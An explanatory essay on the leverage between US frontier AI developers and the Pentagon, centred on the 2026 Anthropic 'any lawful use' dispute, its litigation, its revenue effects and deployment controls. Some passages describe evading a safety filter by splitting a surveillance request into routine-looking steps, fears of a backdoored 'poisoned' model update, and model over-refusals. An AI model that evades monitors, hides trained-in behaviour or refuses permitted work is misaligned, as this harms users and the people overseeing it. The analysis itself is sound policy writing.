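# Leverage between frontier AI developers and the national-security state

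## Who the parties are and what leverage means

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Elon Musk's xAI. The national-security state consists of the defence, intelligence and security agencies, plus the White House and the export-control offices when they act for security reasons. Most of the recent dealings between the two involve the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

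The agencies want models that no government laboratory has built. The developers want customers and official goodwill, and they operate under laws that the same government enforces. One resulting worry is that defence money and security ties make developers less willing to slow down, refuse uses or publish safety findings. Another is whether a government could compel, stop or protect a developer in a crisis over a dangerous model.

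In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google then published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

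Over the following years the developers loosened their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude the same year. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its website. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of up to $200 million each, though the amount actually spent can be much less. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and the talks grew into the contract dispute of 2026.

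### Leverage and its neighbours

Leverage is the ability to change another party's choice by harming it or withholding a benefit, at a loss one can bear. A customer that threatens to drop its only supplier is bluffing unless it can do without the goods. Leverage therefore depends on each side's outside option, meaning what that side would do if the relationship ended. A party with a better outside option has less to fear from the other's threats.

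For example, at a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic's representatives that they had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the "all lawful uses" term. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain government systems, and would keep it from working with the department's partners. This account is undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling largely in Anthropic's favor. Hegseth also claimed that the Pentagon had a strong outside option, saying it had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic still refused. A threat of serious harm can fail if the target would rather accept the harm than give up what is demanded. However, Anthropic had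 already agreed during the talks to drop most of its other restrictions, and it is hard to say how much of that was due to pressure and how much to persuasion.

Authority is a legal right to command, so it doesn't depend on bargaining. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security rules for the Pentagon's cloud services. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), one designated official approves and revokes the authorisations that commercial services need to hold military data. A provider that falls out of compliance can fix the fault or lose its authorisation. Authority is harder to distinguish from leverage when an official threatens to use a legal power unless a company concedes something. Hegseth did this at the February meeting too, when he raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers.

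Influence is persuasion, as in the emails that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between December 2025 and March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He did not threaten a penalty if the Pentagon disagreed. He repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor, which made it easier for the Pentagon to refuse and was nearly the opposite of a threat. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but did not change his terms.

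A party is dependent when it has no good outside option, even if no one has threatened it. In February 2026 a Pentagon official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Sources told Defense One (2026) that a replacement could take twelve months or longer, though a defence official in the same article expected more frontier models on the Pentagon's own AI platform before summer. By May the Pentagon had improved its outside options through agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. Michael explained that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

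Capture is the hardest of these to observe. A captured party has come to share the other side's aims, so it no longer needs pushing. Google may be an example. In spring 2026, when employees objected to a new classified contract, the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The memo suggests a change of heart since the 2018 pledge, but it is weak evidence either way, because a company responding to leverage or ordinary competition might have written the same thing. Nolan also reports that Google could argue that refusing the Pentagon's language carried serious legal and business risks, and that its competitors had already signed. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what Google would do if the contract and the risk both disappeared, which nobody outside the company knows.

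### How a model reaches a classified network

A developer's leverage depends partly on who holds the model, who runs it, and who can switch it off. Claude is the best-documented case because the litigation put its arrangements on the public record.

The developer first trains a model and then adapts it for national-security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a version built on feedback from agencies. It refuses less often when handling classified material and is better at understanding intelligence documents and the languages agencies care about. The Pentagon had been using it since March 2025. The ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for its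 work.

A model that handles Secret data must also run on infrastructure that is dedicated to such data and separate from the provider's other systems. Only a company under contract to a federal agency may provide that infrastructure. Most AI developers don't own any, so they go through a company that does, such as Amazon, whose cloud business, AWS, has an approved "Secret Region." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic owed its early lead at the Pentagon partly to a partnership that the intelligence agencies formed with Amazon in 2013. A prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, can also build the model into its own product. Claude reached classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit sold by the data-analysis company Palantir, which grew out of the project that Google left.

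The next stage is security authorisation, which has two steps. DISA first assesses the cloud service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorisation for data up to a stated Impact Level. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. (Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, which DISA's rules for cloud providers do not cover.) An official in the unit that wants to use the service must then accept the risk for that particular use and grant an authority to operate. The provisional authorisation applies to a single service rather than to the company. An application that runs on another firm's approved cloud still needs its own provisional authorisation and may lose it if the cloud loses approval, so a developer's access to a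 classified network can depend on another firm keeping its approval.

These authorisations cover whether a service can protect the data inside it, and the model's behaviour is tested separately. Each time Anthropic offers a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations before anyone approves it for operations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, and only responds to feedback and requests. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting for a facility clearance, which permits a company to handle classified work.

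Finally, as of January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon platforms was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and certain kinds of intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### What a developer can do once the model is running

Anthropic has very little technical control over how the Pentagon uses Claude. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: the training that shapes its behaviour, safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards are limited. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The U.S. District Court for the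 Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

These facts come largely from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, which may be a reason to discount them. But the government had strong reason to contradict the declaration and instead changed its own position. In mid-March 2026, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and the government's lawyers afterwards conceded that real-time access was not the true concern.

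The developer's remaining leverage comes mostly before delivery, when it decides how to train the model. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Michael described to reporters a scenario in which Claude works out mid-mission what its operators are doing "and it stops working". A deployed Claude model is static and learns nothing lasting from its users, so it cannot come to object over time. It could still refuse a request, without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because Anthropic trained it to refuse requests of that sort. The Pentagon's defence against such surprises is testing before deployment, which works only to the extent that testers think to try the right prompts.

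The developer can also hold the customer to the contract by complaining, suing or ending the agreement. But it must first learn of a breach, and because it cannot see the prompts, it will tend to hear of one second-hand, from contractors, officials or the press.

The developer's strongest remaining leverage is probably its ability to withhold the next model. Engineers cannot patch Claude as they would ordinary software, since a new version means training a new model to replace the old one. If a developer stops supplying the Pentagon, the Pentagon still has a working model, but it slowly falls behind the models that the Pentagon's rivals and everyone else can buy. This pressure builds over months, so it would not stop an operation already under way.

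The government's fallback argument also concerns new versions. Its lawyers told the court that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, meaning one with hidden behaviour trained in. The judge, Rita Lin, found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of any such plan, and noted that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. Her second point removes the reason for singling out Anthropic, but it also implies that the Pentagon must place considerable trust in whoever trains its models.

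Other arrangements are technically possible. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one in which its models stay in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. OpenAI says that this lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits, and that it could terminate the contract over a violation. If the description is accurate, OpenAI has more control over a running model than Anthropic ever had, and is closer to the kind of supplier Michael said he feared. The evidence is OpenAI's own account and the contract excerpts it chose to publish.

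Google, by contrast, agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Its contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to wording quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google may therefore run filters on a classified network but still have to loosen them when the government asks.

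## How much defence money and personal ties matter to developers

The simplest explanation for concessions like Google's is money. On this account, defence revenue is valuable to a developer, losing it would hurt, and managers foresee this and so soften their positions. The explanation depends on all four claims, and the first is weak if "defence revenue" means only what the Pentagon pays a developer directly.

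### What the Pentagon pays directly

Anthropic's 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company took in about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so at that pace the award could have supplied about 4 percent of its revenue. Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* reports that revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. At that rate, $100 million a year is about 0.15 percent of revenue.

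OpenAI's award had the same ceiling. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so $100 million a year is at most half a percent of that. The share is lower today because OpenAI has kept growing.

The ceiling doesn't cover everything, however. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in March 2026 that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He also said that annualized public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and that Anthropic expected multiple billions of dollars from this business within five years. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had an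 incentive to describe a large loss. But if its managers believed the projection, they had future revenue to protect as well as the current contracts.

### Losses beyond the contracts

The larger financial exposure is indirect, through customers that also do business with the military. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no firm doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, if the restrictions stood in full, it feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss at "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue.

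Defence contractors use Claude inside products they sell to the government and to help write those products. Four trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Their members had spent weeks trying to work out whether they had to re-engineer their products, with no clear guidance on those that already contained Claude's work. The damage also spread to civilian agencies, where one partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, costing Anthropic an expected pipeline of more than $100 million.

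Cloud companies are another channel, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their customers and also serve the government. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that every federal supplier might have to certify that it had no exposure to Anthropic, and that Anthropic might then not remain viable in the United States. That argument assumes the broadest reading of the ban. Amodei told customers that the Pentagon's formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

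Anthropic was thus telling its customers that the ban was narrow while telling a court that it could cost billions. Each claim suited its audience, but the two are compatible. Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, had adjusted the estimate for how likely each customer was to read the ban broadly, and a customer who leaves out of unnecessary caution costs the company as much revenue as one who has to leave.

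Some of the anxious customers had no obvious connection to defence. More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The Standard reports that the dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million combined. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial-technology firm halved a $10 million one. In total, about $200 million in commercial deals was in doubt, and some of these deals may only have been delayed. The "multiple billions" figure therefore depends mostly on a projection of what other customers would do.

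Investors matter too. Rao said the government's actions would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. When the company filed to sell shares to the public in October, it warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulatory action (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

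By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it needs years of rapid growth, outside capital or both. Shareholders who dislike a quarrel with the Pentagon will have little say in it, because a trust elects most of the board and the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders can still sell, which would lower the share price and make new capital more expensive.

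The feared collapse has not happened so far. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter growth at 45 percent, which implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, even though the Pentagon said by mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune 2026). This growth is good evidence that Anthropic can bear the direct loss of Pentagon business, but much weaker evidence about the indirect loss of other customers. A judge suspended the main restrictions on 26 March, before most customers had to act on them.

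### The price of a refusal

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of loss combine. Suppose that a developer keeps a restriction only if

V > D + p × I

where V is what the restriction is worth to the developer, D is the direct revenue it would lose, p is the probability of punishment, and I is the indirect loss if punishment comes.

This example covers Anthropic in late February 2026 and counts one year of revenue. D is $150 million, from Ramasamy's declaration. I is assumed to be $3 billion, a cautious reading of "multiple billions". The values of p, the chance that the government imposes a broad penalty that lasts long enough to do the damage, are also assumptions.

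| Situation | p (assumed) | D (court filing) | p × I (I assumed to be $3bn) | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract dispute | 1% | $150m | $30m | $180m |
| The two terms are equal | 5% | $150m | $150m | $300m |
| Threat that courts will probably block | 20% | $150m | $600m | $750m |
| Explicit threat that will probably hold | 70% | $150m | $2,100m | $2,250m |

The indirect term makes up more than half of the total once the chance of punishment passes 5 percent, and 93 percent in the last row. The result is not very sensitive to the guess about I, the indirect loss. The break-even point is 7.5 percent if I is $2 billion and 3 percent if it is $5 billion.

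The expected loss is much smaller under Amodei's narrow reading of the ban. Anthropic expected more than $500 million a year from the public sector in 2026, of which about $350 million is not already counted in D. If the indirect loss were only that $350 million, a 70 percent chance of punishment would add $245 million to the $150 million in D, for a total of $395 million. The indirect term would still be larger than D.

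A government's leverage over a developer of this size therefore comes from its ability to frighten other customers away, and it gains little by only ending its own purchases. By the same arithmetic, a court that cuts the probability of lasting punishment from 70 to 20 percent saves the developer $1.5 billion in expected losses, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

The example makes some large simplifications, such as counting revenue instead of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was only 11 percent, and at that margin $3 billion of sales brings in about $330 million of profit. The true loss would probably be higher because training costs don't fall when a customer leaves, though the company could sell some of the freed computing capacity. The balance could also change as government business grows. If direct revenue reached $2 billion a year and the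 indirect loss stayed at $3 billion, the direct term would be larger unless punishment were more than 67 percent likely.

V is the hardest term to estimate. It includes the managers' convictions, the staff and customers they would lose by giving way, and the harm to the company if its model failed in a weapon. Anthropic told the court that dropping its last restrictions would erode its founding purpose. Managers who believe that may be unwilling to drop them for any amount of money.

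### Whether fear produces concessions

The third premise, that managers foresee the loss, is easy to accept for 2026. Hegseth warned Anthropic three days before the ban. Every other developer could then see what happened, and the court found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google loosened their rules in 2024 and early 2025, when an American developer had little reason to expect such a designation, so fear of one is a poor explanation for their decisions. Hope of new business or a sincere change of view could explain them.

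The evidence for the last premise is mixed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept two, knowing the consequences. On the day of the ban, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on those two. Eight months later it told investors that it might remain a target and had no plans to behave differently, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Rivals accepted broader terms, but they may have been willing to do so without any threat.

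Fear of penalties can also drive companies to stop selling to the government. TechNet and the other associations argued that technology firms will reconsider whether such sales are worth the risk. If they left, the Pentagon would lose suppliers without gaining concessions. But leaving during a dispute may not be safe, since Amodei's offer of an orderly exit did not prevent the penalties. A company that never sold to the Pentagon would have fewer reasons for a dispute with it. Google could not withdraw cleanly, because its cloud business also serves the government.

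### Former officials, reservists and lobbyists

Personal ties could soften a company's positions without the government threatening it. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. A year later the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former research chief. The other two came from Meta and Palantir.

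Anthropic has comparable ties. The trust that elects most of its board has trustees with expertise in national security, among other fields. In 2025 the trust added Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington.

People with ties to both a developer and a security agency can explain the agency's needs to the company and the company's worries to the agency. Unlike an ordinary adviser, a reserve officer also takes an oath and owes duties to the Army. It is difficult to show that these ties changed a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both had people with national-security backgrounds in governance roles, but only OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Companies that already want defence work are also more likely to recruit former officials, so even a perfect correlation between ties and concessions would be weak evidence that the ties caused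 the concessions.

Staff with security clearances are in a more awkward position. They can't discuss classified work with colleagues who lack clearance, so those colleagues must rely on what cleared staff are allowed to say about it. The government can also withdraw a clearance on which someone's career depends, which gives cleared staff a reason to avoid conflict with it. But people whose work depends on the government do sometimes oppose it. Ramasamy, whose job was to sell to the government, supplied much of Anthropic's evidence against the Pentagon.

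Lobbying mostly gives companies influence over officials, rather than the reverse. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenues, and their expertise may give them more influence than the money does. When the government restricted Anthropic's exports in June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case.

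Political loyalty may matter more than any of these ties. Amodei told employees in an internal memo, which the news site The Information published, that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported President Trump and had supported AI regulation. He wrote the memo within hours of the ban, and his account of the Pentagon's motives is a guess from one side of the dispute.

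### Staff, customers and reputation

A developer that gives in to the Pentagon can also lose people it needs. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and rivals will hire them. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in a court brief. The brief's 38 signatories argued that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Their support for a competitor suggests real conviction, though they are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff.

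Business customers worried about being associated with Anthropic, but the public seemed to like the refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. A burst of downloads is worth much less than a large corporate contract unless the new users stay and pay. Reputation probably matters more to Anthropic than to other developers, because it recruits and sells partly on its commitment to safety. Abandoning a restriction it had called essential would damage that reputation. People have many other reasons to work at Google and buy from it, which may help explain why staff protests there succeeded in 2018 but failed in 2026.

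## Refusing military uses: the dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Claude already ran on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, under Anthropic's usage policy. For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon instead wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the clause was also to cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors.

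Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its July 2025 contract, like those of Google, OpenAI and xAI, was for prototypes that would "improve military advantage" in areas from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle reports these terms in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), using more than 400 pages of contract papers from a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

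### From the first talks to the refusal

Michael and Amodei discussed the issue directly in December. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later cited it as proof that the company wanted a role in approving operations.

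On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon made its demand standing policy. Hegseth told senior leaders in a memorandum that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the acquisition office 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

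The memorandum probably made a compromise harder, because any special limit for Anthropic would be an exception to Hegseth's own order. It also showed how much the Pentagon needed the developers, since it called for deploying their newest models within 30 days of public release.

After weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei in January that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". On 15 January Amodei replied with a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He based them on how Claude behaves and where it fails, and said he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

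Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei each complained about the "noise".

Anthropic eventually agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", set the deadline of 27 February and raised the Defense Production Act as a way to compel supply. Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On 26 February he publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede", though the company said it was not walking away from negotiations (O'Brien, 2026). The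 government announced its ban the next day.

The talks continued even then. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", and a day later he posted that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had come very close to a deal. The email suggests that the remaining gap in wording was small, but Michael sent it after the punishment began, and either side may have changed its position by then.

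### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that no private company should dictate the military's options, a warning from Michael recounted in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026). Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. If the military accepted one vendor's moral conditions, it would also have trouble rejecting another's, and commanders would have to know which private rules applied to which software.

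The Pentagon also argued that a vendor's limit can act as a veto in combat. Suppose missiles are approaching a ship faster than its crew can respond, and a system built on Claude could choose targets and fire. Amodei had distinguished defensive from offensive weapons, which might have allowed the system to shoot down the missiles. Michael rejected the distinction, writing, "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." The same system might also need to hit the launchers on shore. If the contract forbids that, the officers must leave the system off or, on Michael's account, call Anthropic in the middle of the attack, when a slow answer would have the same effect as a refusal.

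Finally, existing rules may already be enough. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Yudilevich quotes, said the US military had used autonomous weapon systems for more than 40 years. OpenAI says the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use its models for it. On this view, Anthropic's limits would add friction without preventing anything officials planned to do.

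The claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations is the weakest part of this case. The California court found no evidence that the company sought any say beyond its usage policy, and an exception on request would have loosened that policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. (A federal appeals court was more deferential in a parallel case in September, holding that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.)

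Yet a contract could give Anthropic a veto even without an off switch or a seat in the command room, because officers who obey the contract are bound by its restrictions. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on the Pentagon's alternatives. If Hegseth really had many other vendors, he could have bought a less restricted model, and Anthropic would have had no veto. The official who admitted that Claude would be hard to replace therefore gave the Pentagon a better argument than Hegseth did.

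### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons mostly on engineering grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy and says even fully autonomous ones may prove critical. But he argues that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved. He told WBUR (2026) that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved.

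A language model can respond in ways its trainers did not intend, and the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. In an autonomous weapon, nobody would be there to catch the mistake. A flaw in the model would also be present in every weapon that ran it, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another. The fact that autonomous weapons have been around for 40 years may not be very reassuring, because, as Yudilevich notes, those systems use older technologies that the Pentagon tested thoroughly. A system built for one narrow job is easier to test than a general-purpose model that can receive almost any input.

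Anthropic's clause would be unnecessary if the Pentagon's own testing could be relied on to reject Claude when it is too unreliable. But the January memorandum listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to be eliminated, and set up a board that can waive requirements not found in statute. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, is a department policy, so Hegseth's order makes it a less dependable safeguard even if the board never waives it. Amodei also says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

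The surveillance argument is about gaps in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and combining them for everyone would once have required too many analysts to be practical, so the law never had to forbid it. AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" at massive scale. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

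A critic can accept all of that and still say that Congress should close the gap. Congress was far from doing so in April, according to Axios, but its slowness doesn't give a company the right to make law. Anthropic answers that it was only choosing what to sell. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the company has never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. This is a good answer as long as the Pentagon has the outside option of buying elsewhere.

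Better models would probably weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, at least the part that rests on reliability, but strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making such surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

### What the other developers accepted

By 27 February OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to contracts for all lawful purposes, and xAI had also agreed to some classified deployment, according to Fortune (2026). That same day OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks. (Financial disclosures show that Michael had held xAI stock, as The Next Web notes. This is a reason for suspicion, but the demand for "any lawful use" came from Hegseth's memorandum and applied to every vendor.)

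OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the limits mostly refer to existing rules. One clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports this for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date, but the sentence about human control has no date. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, since it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That would keep the model out of a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a connected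 drone unless OpenAI's filters or staff prevented it.

Under pressure from angry users, OpenAI published details of the contract and took questions from the public, according to The Decoder. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The term specifically covers personal data that the government has bought, which was Amodei's example. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" had only raised more questions.

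Amodei was harsher, accusing rivals of colluding with the Pentagon to produce "safety theater" for the benefit of employees, in a leaked memo to staff quoted by Gizmodo. He was not a neutral judge, and he wrote before the amendment. With the amendment, the Pentagon accepted an explicit limit on surveillance within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. It may have accepted OpenAI's term because the term begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which leaves the law as the standard, or because the Pentagon preferred OpenAI by then.

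Google signed in late April for "any lawful government purpose". It can recommend restrictions but not impose them, Android Authority (2026) reports.

Employees at both Google and OpenAI objected. Before the February deadline, more than 330 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed a letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic. The letter said of the Pentagon, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The February letter identified the employees' problem correctly, since one company's refusal hurts the Pentagon much less when others are willing to sign, and employees can't control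 what other companies do.

### What each kind of limit would stop

These contracts differ in how much they rely on promises to follow the law, additional limits and technical safeguards. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys phone-location records from a data broker. The office asks a model to identify everyone who attended a protest in an American city and compile a profile of each person. The stated aim is to find foreign agents in the crowd.

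A promise to follow existing law would probably not stop this. The office needs no warrant to buy the records. Pentagon rules require a foreign intelligence purpose, and the office has given one. A court or an inspector might eventually decide the purpose was a pretext, but the profiles would exist by then. Based on press reports, the Google and xAI agreements would add no further restriction. OpenAI's original wording added little, because it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only in line with the same legal authorities.

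Anthropic's contractual limit would forbid the search, since profiling everyone at a protest is mass surveillance on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's amended term fits the case even more closely because it mentions purchased data, but it covers only "deliberate" tracking of Americans. The office could say it was looking for foreigners and picked up the Americans by accident. Under either contract, officials who ignored the term would still get their profiles. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it would learn of the breach only if somebody disclosed it.

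A technical safeguard could block the request immediately if, for example, one of OpenAI's cloud filters recognised it as an attempt to profile a crowd. But the office could divide the job into small steps that look like routine analysis, such as matching one phone to one address. The same filter might also block a lawful search for a real spy, the kind of failure the Pentagon fears. It had asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A filter protects against the customer only while the developer controls it. OpenAI says it has kept full discretion over its safeguards, while Google agreed to adjust its own on request.

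The contract and the filter are therefore more effective together, because monitoring lets a developer discover a breach and a contractual limit gives it the right to respond. Anthropic had that right but no way to discover breaches, while OpenAI has some of both, if its description is accurate.

### Whether defence ties weakened refusal

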